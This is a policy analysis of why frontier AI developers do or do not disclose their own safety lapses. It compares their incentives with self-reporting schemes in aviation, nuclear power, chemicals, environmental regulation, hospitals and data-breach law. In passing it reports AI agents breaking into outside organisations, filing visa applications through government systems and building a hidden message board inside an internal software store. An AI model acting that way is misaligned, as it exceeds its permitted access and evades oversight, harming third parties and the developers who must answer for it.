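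Anthropic reported its own lapse in October, but the government still condemned the incident. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), the company told the State Department on 8 October about the 20 visa applications, 19 from August and one from May. It published its own account the next day. There is no sign that the department had noticed the applications on its own. The White House task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and announced that AI companies must report and fix such incidents.

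This order was the task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It applied to every AI company, so Anthropic's report led to a new duty for its rivals. The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That threat is aimed at companies that stay silent, though the order named no penalties. Anthropic had disclosed, but it still received the FTC's subpoena five days after the order.

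### Customers, investors and recruits

Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic or OpenAI enough to show in revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This was slow growth for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to models that users disliked, data retention problems and an impressive competing model from OpenAI, without mentioning safety disclosures. Anthropic also did worse than OpenAI in a quarter when OpenAI had to explain both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki. If customers cared mainly about safety lapses, OpenAI should have lost ground instead.

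Revenue figures can't rule out a smaller effect. Losing 1% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $168 million in the quarter, which is 168 times the largest fine that California's SB 53 allows for a single violation, but the loss would be undetectable against revenue growth of 45%. Comparing Anthropic with developers that disclosed less doesn't help much, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising.

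Investors have more detailed evidence in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October. A US company publishes this document before it first sells shares to the public. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

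Two of the filing's warnings are relevant to disclosure. Anthropic says that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The company has about $131 billion on hand and could pay almost any plausible fine, so an order to redesign its models might hurt it more than a fine would. Anthropic also warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which Stanciuc (2026) highlights in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

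The second warning concerns Anthropic's stance on AI safety rather than its lapses, so it is not an admission that disclosing lapses hurts a developer. A company that campaigned for regulation and never had an incident could face the same backlash. Ferguson, for example, has accused AI companies of frightening Americans to win rules that would keep smaller competitors out. An official who thinks this way may also distrust a developer's account of its own failures.

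The two warnings show that Anthropic considers these losses possible, but not that it expects them to be large. The State of AI, an industry publication, points out that Anthropic's earlier talk of catastrophe helped its brand, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability. That makes the warnings more credible than a press release. But investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to list every risk. Mowshowitz calls much of the filing boilerplate and thinks it plays down the dangers of AI.

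There is very little evidence on how disclosure affects recruitment. *The State of AI* describes one employee, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. If more recruits think this way, a reputation for safety helps a developer hire, but admitting lapses could either strengthen or damage that reputation.

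### What a good grade rewards

The most visible reward for openness is a good grade from outside reviewers. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, compared with a D+ for Meta and a D for xAI. This was Anthropic's highest grade in the index's six categories.

But a developer can do well in this subject without admitting any lapses. Only one of its ten indicators, on serious incident reporting and notifying governments, clearly concerns incidents. Others cover publishing the instructions that guide a model's behaviour, signing voluntary commitments and answering the institute's own survey. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B−, although OpenAI had admitted in May to errors in training and Google had published nothing comparable.

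The reward is also small. A B− is worth 2.7 points on the index's scale and a B+ is worth 3.3, so if all six subjects counted equally, moving from one to the other would raise a developer's overall score by only 0.1. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in the same edition, despite its May admission.

The index could even penalise disclosure. A new indicator under "current harms" assesses how companies handle major safety incidents. Reviewers can consider incidents that a company reports, but not those it keeps hidden. A good response may offset the harm to the company's grade, and the next edition should give some idea of whether it does. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer index on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the July intrusions or anything that followed.

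### A comparison that would isolate the penalty

Anthropic's three intrusions and Google's are the most similar cases on record. Both involved three organisations and tests with an outside firm, but Anthropic published promptly, while Google did so only after a newspaper inquired. Anthropic has since received questions from Congress, a subpoena for documents and demands for testimony, while nothing similar has become public about Google. This is probably the best evidence that disclosing promptly attracts scrutiny that quieter rivals escape.

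Even this pair differs in important ways. By the time the FTC sent its subpoenas, Anthropic had also reported the visa applications, which involved the federal government directly. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, partly because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. Officials may have learned of Google's intrusions later and had less time to respond, or they may be questioning Google in private.

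The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic instead fits the view that officials were responding to the lapse itself, or to concealment. OpenAI, whose breach was more serious and whose victim spoke first, got most of the lawsuits and investigations. It then faced the consequences of its silence about the wiki. But OpenAI was also a prominent target for unrelated reasons. A group of states sued it in October over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and other users.

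Events also came too close together to separate their effects on OpenAI's reputation. Between 28 and 30 September, Florida asked for its injunction, OpenAI announced it was halting the release of a model that had done poorly in safety tests, the law group sued over Hugging Face, and the FTC confirmed its investigation.

To isolate the disclosure penalty, researchers would need a list of lapses from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as an inspector with access to every developer's logs. They could then compare disclosed lapses with hidden ones of similar severity, including those that never came out.

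Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector finds 40 similar lapses. Developers disclosed 10 of them and lost an average of 4 units on each. Outsiders uncovered 6 of the other 30, with an average loss of 12, and the remaining 24 never became public and caused no loss. The average loss from staying silent was therefore 2.4, which is 1.6 less than the average loss from disclosing. A researcher who could see only the public cases would compare 4 with 12 and wrongly conclude that disclosure had reduced the average loss by 8.

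Developers would still have chosen which lapses to publish, and they might have picked the ones they expected the public to forgive. If an inspector examined some developers' logs at random and published what it found, researchers could measure the damage from lapses that developers hadn't chosen to reveal. They could then estimate how much of the difference between published and hidden lapses comes from developers' choices about what to publish.

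Share prices could provide a quicker but cruder measure. Anthropic plans to list its shares on Nasdaq, where traders would react to each new admission within minutes. But the change in price would combine the effects of the lapse and the disclosure. Traders also can't react to lapses they never hear about, so researchers would still need the inspector's list to measure the effect of staying silent.

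## How other industries made self-reporting common

Pilots, nuclear operators, chemical companies, hospitals and businesses hit by hackers have all had reasons to hide their mistakes, but some of them now report mistakes routinely. The arrangements that led to this differ mainly in which deterrent to reporting they removed. Researchers have studied several of these arrangements with better data than anyone has on AI developers.

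### Protecting the person who reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

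The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to run the system because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage trust. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began taking reports in April 1976.

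NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the limited immunity given to pilots who break a rule and report it within 10 days. If the violation was inadvertent, the FAA may still record it but won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, cases that reveal incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A federal regulation quoted in NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the report itself as evidence, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

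NASA's staff remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved, return the reporter's name slip as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. Reporting a mistake takes a few minutes, does the pilot no harm if nobody else noticed it, and may save the pilot's licence if somebody did.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. Of the 2.3 million reports so far, about one in 280 has led to an alert to an organisation that could fix the problem. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

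These numbers show that people are willing to report, but not how much safer flying became as a result, because there is no comparable aviation system without such reports. The volume also depends partly on how many people are flying. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA doesn't verify the reports. The total also doesn't measure what share of mistakes people report. That share can be very high when nobody is to blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems.

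US railways copied the model with much less success. Their system is also confidential and run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*. Confidentiality and a trusted host were evidently not enough. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval, whereas the railway system needed companies to join. The FAA had also involved the aviation industry early in the design of its system.

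### Peer pressure with and without sanctions

The nuclear industry's system deals with companies rather than individuals. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, takes its title from the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant would threaten them all. The institute sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant. The institute gives the utility its findings in confidence, so the utility can show its faults to experts without making them public.

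The utilities were under pressure to act on the findings, even though these were confidential. Their chief executives learned at private meetings how their plants compared with others. The insurer that the utilities jointly own required them to belong to the institute and considered its evaluations when setting premiums. The last resort was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

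Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But his evidence is a detailed case study, and there were no similar American utilities outside the institute to compare with its members. Regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

The chemical industry tried peer pressure without a regulator to back it up. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade, and industry polls suggested most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

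Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Where no law applies, AI developers likewise write their own safety frameworks and decide whether they have followed them.

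King and Lenox tested the programme using records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members began with higher emissions than comparable companies and then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They found no evidence with either method that membership had helped.

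The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, only non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Membership could also have hidden poor performance, because outsiders could not tell members with poor records from those with good ones. Members might instead have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

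Responsible Care was mainly a set of promises about conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about self-reporting, but it does show how easily companies can sign a common code without changing their behaviour. King and Lenox could discover this only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme, and no such record exists for AI developers' lapses.

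In 2005 the association began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors. Two studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

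Certification may still have had an effect that those results missed, especially on accidents, which are rare enough that a modest effect would be hard to detect. Estimates of the original programme's effect on accidents are also more favourable than the emissions results, though they vary greatly with the statistical method. But certification clearly didn't transform the programme. The codes mostly specified procedures for companies to have, and an auditor can confirm that a procedure exists without making it work any better. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same difficulty if the developer promised only to "consider" safeguards in its framework.

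### Leniency for companies that confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages companies to report their own violations by reducing or waiving civil penalties. Its 1995 Audit Policy covers violations that a company finds through its own audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days, according to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*. The agency can still recover money that the company saved by breaking the rules, so reporting a violation doesn't make it profitable.

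Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that used the policy behaved better. Among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, those that committed to policing themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution afterwards, and regulators inspected them less often.

Both effects were concentrated among facilities with good compliance records. Toffel and Short found no evidence that facilities with poor records improved, and regulators didn't significantly relax their scrutiny of them. Self-reporting was therefore a useful sign of good behaviour only when the regulator had other reasons to trust the company. In the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they concluded that the leniency was warranted because companies that self-reported had improved their compliance. But participation was voluntary,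 and managers who already planned to improve compliance may have been more willing to self-report.

Researchers disagree about what makes companies disclose violations. Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that didn't but had been caught breaking environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure.

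The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Regulators often catch violations by inspecting, so the companies they caught had probably been inspected more than the average company that stayed silent. If inspections do push companies to confess, comparing companies that confessed with companies that were caught would tend to hide that effect.

The same study found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that companies tended to disclose reporting violations rather than more serious breaches of emissions limits or permits. This fits the cost-of-disclosure models, which predict that companies volunteer their milder lapses. Anthropic's 2024 list of minor shortfalls resembles this pattern. The EPA can waive its own fine, but it can't stop customers or neighbours from reacting to a serious release of pollution, so the waiver is worth most to companies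 that have little to fear besides the fine.

### Telling the people who were harmed

Hospitals, by contrast, fear that an honest account of a mistake will end up in a malpractice lawsuit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals took the opposite approach and began telling patients what had gone wrong. They investigated mistakes and offered an apology and compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007, adjusting for how often patients used the hospitals.

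| | Before the programme | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by 59% on the same basis. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. But disclosure didn't lead to the surge in claims that hospital lawyers might have feared.

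Kachalia and colleagues later tested a similar disclosure programme at four hospitals in Massachusetts, using other hospitals for comparison. In *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), they reported better trends in new claims and legal defence costs at some of the four. Other outcomes didn't change significantly. The study was better controlled than the earlier one and found smaller benefits, but no hospital's liability trends got worse.

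Michigan's hospitals began admitting mistakes without waiting for their rivals to become more candid. If a hospital gains from disclosure regardless of what others do, there is no collective-action problem. But Michigan had some unusual advantages. Its own insurance company covered both the hospitals and their doctors, so one organisation could decide to admit fault and pay. Injured patients also already know that something has gone wrong, which makes silence risky, and the hospitals told the patients rather than the public.

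When a company loses customers' data, many more people pay attention, including investors. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) found in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* that share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed an attack that the company had withheld.

These figures imply that a company should disclose an attack if the chance of exposure is above 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). The threshold would be higher for the attacks that managers withheld, because Amir and colleagues concluded that these were more severe and would have cost more than 0.7% to disclose. If disclosing one would have cost 2%, the break-even risk would be 56%. The data also leave out every attack that stayed secret. The results therefore support the view that exposure harms companies, but they can't establish that companies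 do better on average by disclosing. Amir and colleagues also estimated that managers disclose when investors already put the chance of an attack at about 40%, which suggests that most companies wait until investors are suspicious.

Data breach notification laws take away companies' choice about whether to disclose. US states adopted these laws at different times in the 2000s, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1%. Kesari (2023), summarised in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1%.

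A breach is still embarrassing under a notification law, but companies no longer have to fear that a rival with the same problem can lawfully say nothing. The law's effect also depends on careful drafting. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

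### What the lasting programmes had in common

The table compares the programmes by who reports to whom, what reporters are protected from, and what can happen to those who don't report.

| Programme | Who reports to whom | Main cost removed | Pressure against silence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Individuals to NASA | Fines, licence suspension, identification | FAA penalties for unreported violations | Over 10,000 reports a month; effect on accidents unknown |
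| Nuclear institute | Utilities to their peers | Publicity | Peers, insurer and regulator | Favourable case study |
| Responsible Care | Companies to their trade association | Very little | Very little | No sign that members cut emissions faster |
| EPA Audit Policy | Companies to the regulator | Part of the fine | Inspections and full penalties | Improvement at facilities with good records |
| Michigan hospitals | Hospitals to the patient | Some litigation | The patient may sue | Fewer claims and lower costs |
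| Breach notification laws | Companies to customers and often officials | Advantage of silent rivals | Legal penalties | Less identity theft |

In the more successful cases, an outside party had a reasonable chance of discovering a hidden mistake and could act on it. Leniency alone would have been a weak incentive. A pilot has no use for immunity from a penalty that the FAA would never impose, and the EPA's penalty discount is worth little to a company that expects no inspection. Responsible Care members faced very little pressure of this kind.

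Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied Responsible Care, similarly writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from governments or campaign groups, check compliance impartially, and have a forum for revising the rules. The disappointing results of certification suggest that impartial checks aren't enough on their own.

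Most of these systems also separated learning from punishment. The FAA had NASA collect the reports, and the nuclear institute normally kept its findings from the regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, which reviews nine industries, observes that few systems try to do both, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. The EPA's policy is a partial exception, and companies seem to use it mostly for minor violations.

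Reporters also need to see some benefit. Pilots can read a monthly newsletter about other people's mistakes, and sometimes see a chart corrected because of a report. The railway companies that left their reporting system thought it achieved nothing. In medicine, insurers helped provide this benefit. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the Closed Claims Project pooled data on malpractice claims and used them to improve practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

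### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA's methods are hard to copy because there are so few frontier developers. Once NASA removes the airline's name from a report about a misread altitude, the report could have come from almost any crew. But if a developer reported that its agents had built a message board inside an internal software store, rivals could probably guess which developer it was. Removing the identifying details would also remove much of what rivals could learn from the report.

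Peer review could be easier in a small industry, because a handful of companies can watch each other closely. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that government regulation limited economic competition between the utilities, so a plant manager lost little by showing a visiting engineer how the plant worked. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a visitor from a rival might learn about an upcoming model while reviewing a safety lapse.

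Nuclear utilities also had a clearer shared interest in preventing accidents than AI developers do. They expected another meltdown to turn the public against every plant in the country. A disaster at one AI developer might turn the public against its rivals too, but customers might instead switch to those rivals. The incidents of 2026 don't settle which is more likely, because officials acted mainly against the companies involved, but a federal reporting order applied to every developer.

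AI changes much faster than these older technologies. A crew that descends too early today makes the same error as the crew of Flight 514, so a lesson from 1974 still applies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. A list of reportable events could be out of date within a year, and insurers' statistics on past losses would always lag behind the latest models.

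Developers also have no agreed list of lapses. Aviation rules define violations for pilots, and emissions limits define them for factories. Each AI developer writes its own framework, so two companies could skip the same test and only one would have broken a rule. Vague definitions also make evasion easier. When US rules on reporting safety defects in cars were unclear, manufacturers denied that faults were defects or that they affected safety, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problems it had disputed.

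No insurer has the influence over AI developers that the nuclear mutual had over utilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that frontier developers may need a dedicated mutual to cover catastrophic risks, but this is only a proposal. Insurers are cautious because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer would also have limited leverage over a company as rich as Anthropic, which could cover most ordinary losses itself.

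The FAA's offer matters to pilots because a suspension would stop them from working. AI developers have no operating licence to lose, and fines under California's SB 53 are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue, so waiving one would barely affect the decision to disclose. Protection from private lawsuits, or from an order to redesign a model, would be a much stronger incentive, but a regulator that offered it would also be giving up more.

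EPA inspectors could tell sincere confessions from cosmetic ones because they already knew each facility's record. AI regulators have almost no independent record of which developers keep their promises, so they could easily reward a company that reports late paperwork but hides a missing safeguard.

Some features of these programmes would still transfer fairly well. Individual engineers could report process errors to an independent body, as pilots do, without waiting for their employers to join. They would need protection from their employers as well as from the state. Pilots have strong unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, while AI researchers have almost none.

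Michigan's approach suits incidents with an identifiable victim. Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, and a developer could go further by paying for the damage and explaining the cause before anyone sues. The hospital results suggest that doing so need not increase claims. They are less relevant to a skipped evaluation or an error in training, where there is no identifiable victim and the lapse may never become known.

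## Voluntary coordination and the Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers have made some voluntary arrangements that could grow into something like NASA's reporting system for pilots or the nuclear utilities' institute, though they have nothing comparable now. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share safety information. In 2026 OpenAI set up a process for disclosing incidents, Anthropic tied some of its commitments to its rivals' conduct, and six companies signed a safety accord with the White House.

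To solve the collective-action problem, an arrangement would have to make developers' breaches of their own safety frameworks public. Others would also need to notice when a company defected, and the company would have to face consequences for defecting.

### What the Forum's members share

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its job included building secure channels for sharing safety information. All of its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member.

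The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Information on threats covers attempts to break into or tamper with a model, including who might make them and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, acting without human direction, or helping to make biological weapons.

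Members exchange this information confidentially and only with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, they may use it for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security. For example, a member that hears about a rival's new hacking capability may use the news to design its own safety tests, but not to plan a product. The restriction can't stop the member from noticing that the rival is ahead, which is the problem in Ding's model.

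The Frontier Model Forum has published little about what its members share. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), it said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts on biology and cybersecurity that could have harmless or harmful uses. It gave no figures and didn't say which members had contributed. It plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum.

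None of the three categories covers a member's breach of its own safety framework. A developer that released a model without a promised filter could share the jailbreaks that got through, but it wouldn't have to disclose that it had promised the filter. A developer that skipped an evaluation would have nothing to share. An error in training might be covered, because it could count as a weakness that compromises a model's safety. Members may use shared information to improve their compliance procedures, which is one of the nine permitted uses, but they have no category for reporting compliance failures.

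### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing two-way exchange among participants, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it. A developer that found its agents inside another company's servers would need all three to stop the agents, notify the authorities and tell other developers how the agents got out, but none of the three is an announcement to the public.

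The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It calls for clearer legal protections but doesn't say what they should be. It also wants governments to ensure that taking part in a sharing scheme doesn't trigger a duty to report, because otherwise companies would "rationally limit what they share".

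The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels. It expects broad reporting duties to overwhelm regulators with minor cases and to discourage companies from passing on early warnings. The second concern is consistent with experience in other industries, where people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. But the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties. If reporting near misses is only voluntary, a company can also leave out the embarrassing ones.

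### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 5 September 2026, the day after outside researchers published their report on the German wiki, OpenAI promised a public process for disclosing incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. It published the process 11 days later, along with its six reports.

Any employee can flag a suspected case, as Fried and Sabin describe it, and safety and alignment teams then review it. A case goes onto one of three tracks:

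- "Ready for disclosure" cases become public within six business days.
- "Minor investigation" cases become public within 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation" cases take longer. These are generally complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. It can also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or because of its responsible-disclosure obligations, which typically require giving others time to fix a flaw before describing it.

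The Hugging Face breach and the wiki would probably both have gone on the slowest track. The six-day and 12-day targets apply mainly to events inside OpenAI, where disclosure is most useful because outsiders are unlikely to find out any other way. For the same reason, outsiders are unlikely to notice if OpenAI misses those targets.

The process also leaves out noncompliance. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which a model behaves in unexpected or concerning ways, so it does not cover company failures such as skipping an evaluation or releasing a model without a promised safeguard.

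OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers reject their case, but nobody outside the company can make OpenAI publish it. OpenAI says it favours transparency when a case's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It is unclear whether any rival has adopted the same process. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a set of reporting rules in its safety framework.

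### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to a collective-action problem. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

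The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, which is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded teams couldn't misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

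Three further commitments depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
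- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these is about disclosure. Anthropic has promised to report its own lapses regardless of what its rivals do, but its promises have gaps. Under its policy, it must publish a risk report every three to six months and discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described. A missing safeguard should therefore become public within months, unless Anthropic redacts it. The disclosure requirements are weaker for breaches that employees report internally. If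 Anthropic confirms one and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must tell its board, but it only "may" tell the public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy doesn't commit it to publishing the result.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, explains why the company moved away from rigid promises. The employee argues that such promises can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and that the old rules put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. The employee also worries that policies like this one make people somewhat afraid to admit mistakes.

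The design of these frameworks may contribute to that fear. According to the post, one of their original purposes was to make it embarrassing for a company to fall short of its own standard, so that it would work harder to meet it. A company can also avoid the embarrassment by hiding the failure. Such frameworks therefore need an independent way of finding failures, or the same pressure that improves safety will also encourage secrecy.

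### "We publish if they publish"

A developer could make the same kind of conditional promise about disclosure, if antitrust law allows it. In the two-developer game, a believable promise from each would be enough for both to disclose when the exposure risk is 40%. At 10%, neither would disclose by choice, but both would gain by binding themselves to disclose together.

The main difficulty is checking whether other developers have kept a promise to disclose their safety lapses. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether its existing conditions apply. Disclosure of lapses is even harder to check, because a developer that reports no lapses may not have had any.

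A better condition would be that rivals report on a regular schedule. Each developer could promise to publish a list of its lapses every quarter, even if the list is empty, and to let an auditor check that it is complete, as long as its rivals do the same. Competitors could easily see whether a list had appeared. A developer with something to hide would have to publish a false list, which is riskier than saying nothing.

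Conditional promises can also produce a stalemate. If two developers each promise to publish once the other has, both can wait forever without breaking their word. They could avoid this by agreeing on a shared publication date, or by giving their reports to a third party, such as the Forum, which would release them once it had both.

The developers would also have to decide how many rivals must take part. Anthropic's second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. Under a similar rule for disclosure, one silent company would release all the others from their promises. If a developer has four rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is only 41%, but the chance that at least three do is 82%. A threshold of three would make the arrangement much more likely to take effect, though the developer might then have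 to disclose its lapses while one competitor does not.

Anthropic's third commitment might already apply to disclosure. Anthropic could probably copy OpenAI's six-day target fairly easily, and if the target counts as a better safeguard, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match it. But the commitment covers measures that reduce severe risks, and whether publishing incident reports qualifies is debatable.

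### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Unlike the Forum, the accord includes xAI and excludes Amazon and Microsoft.

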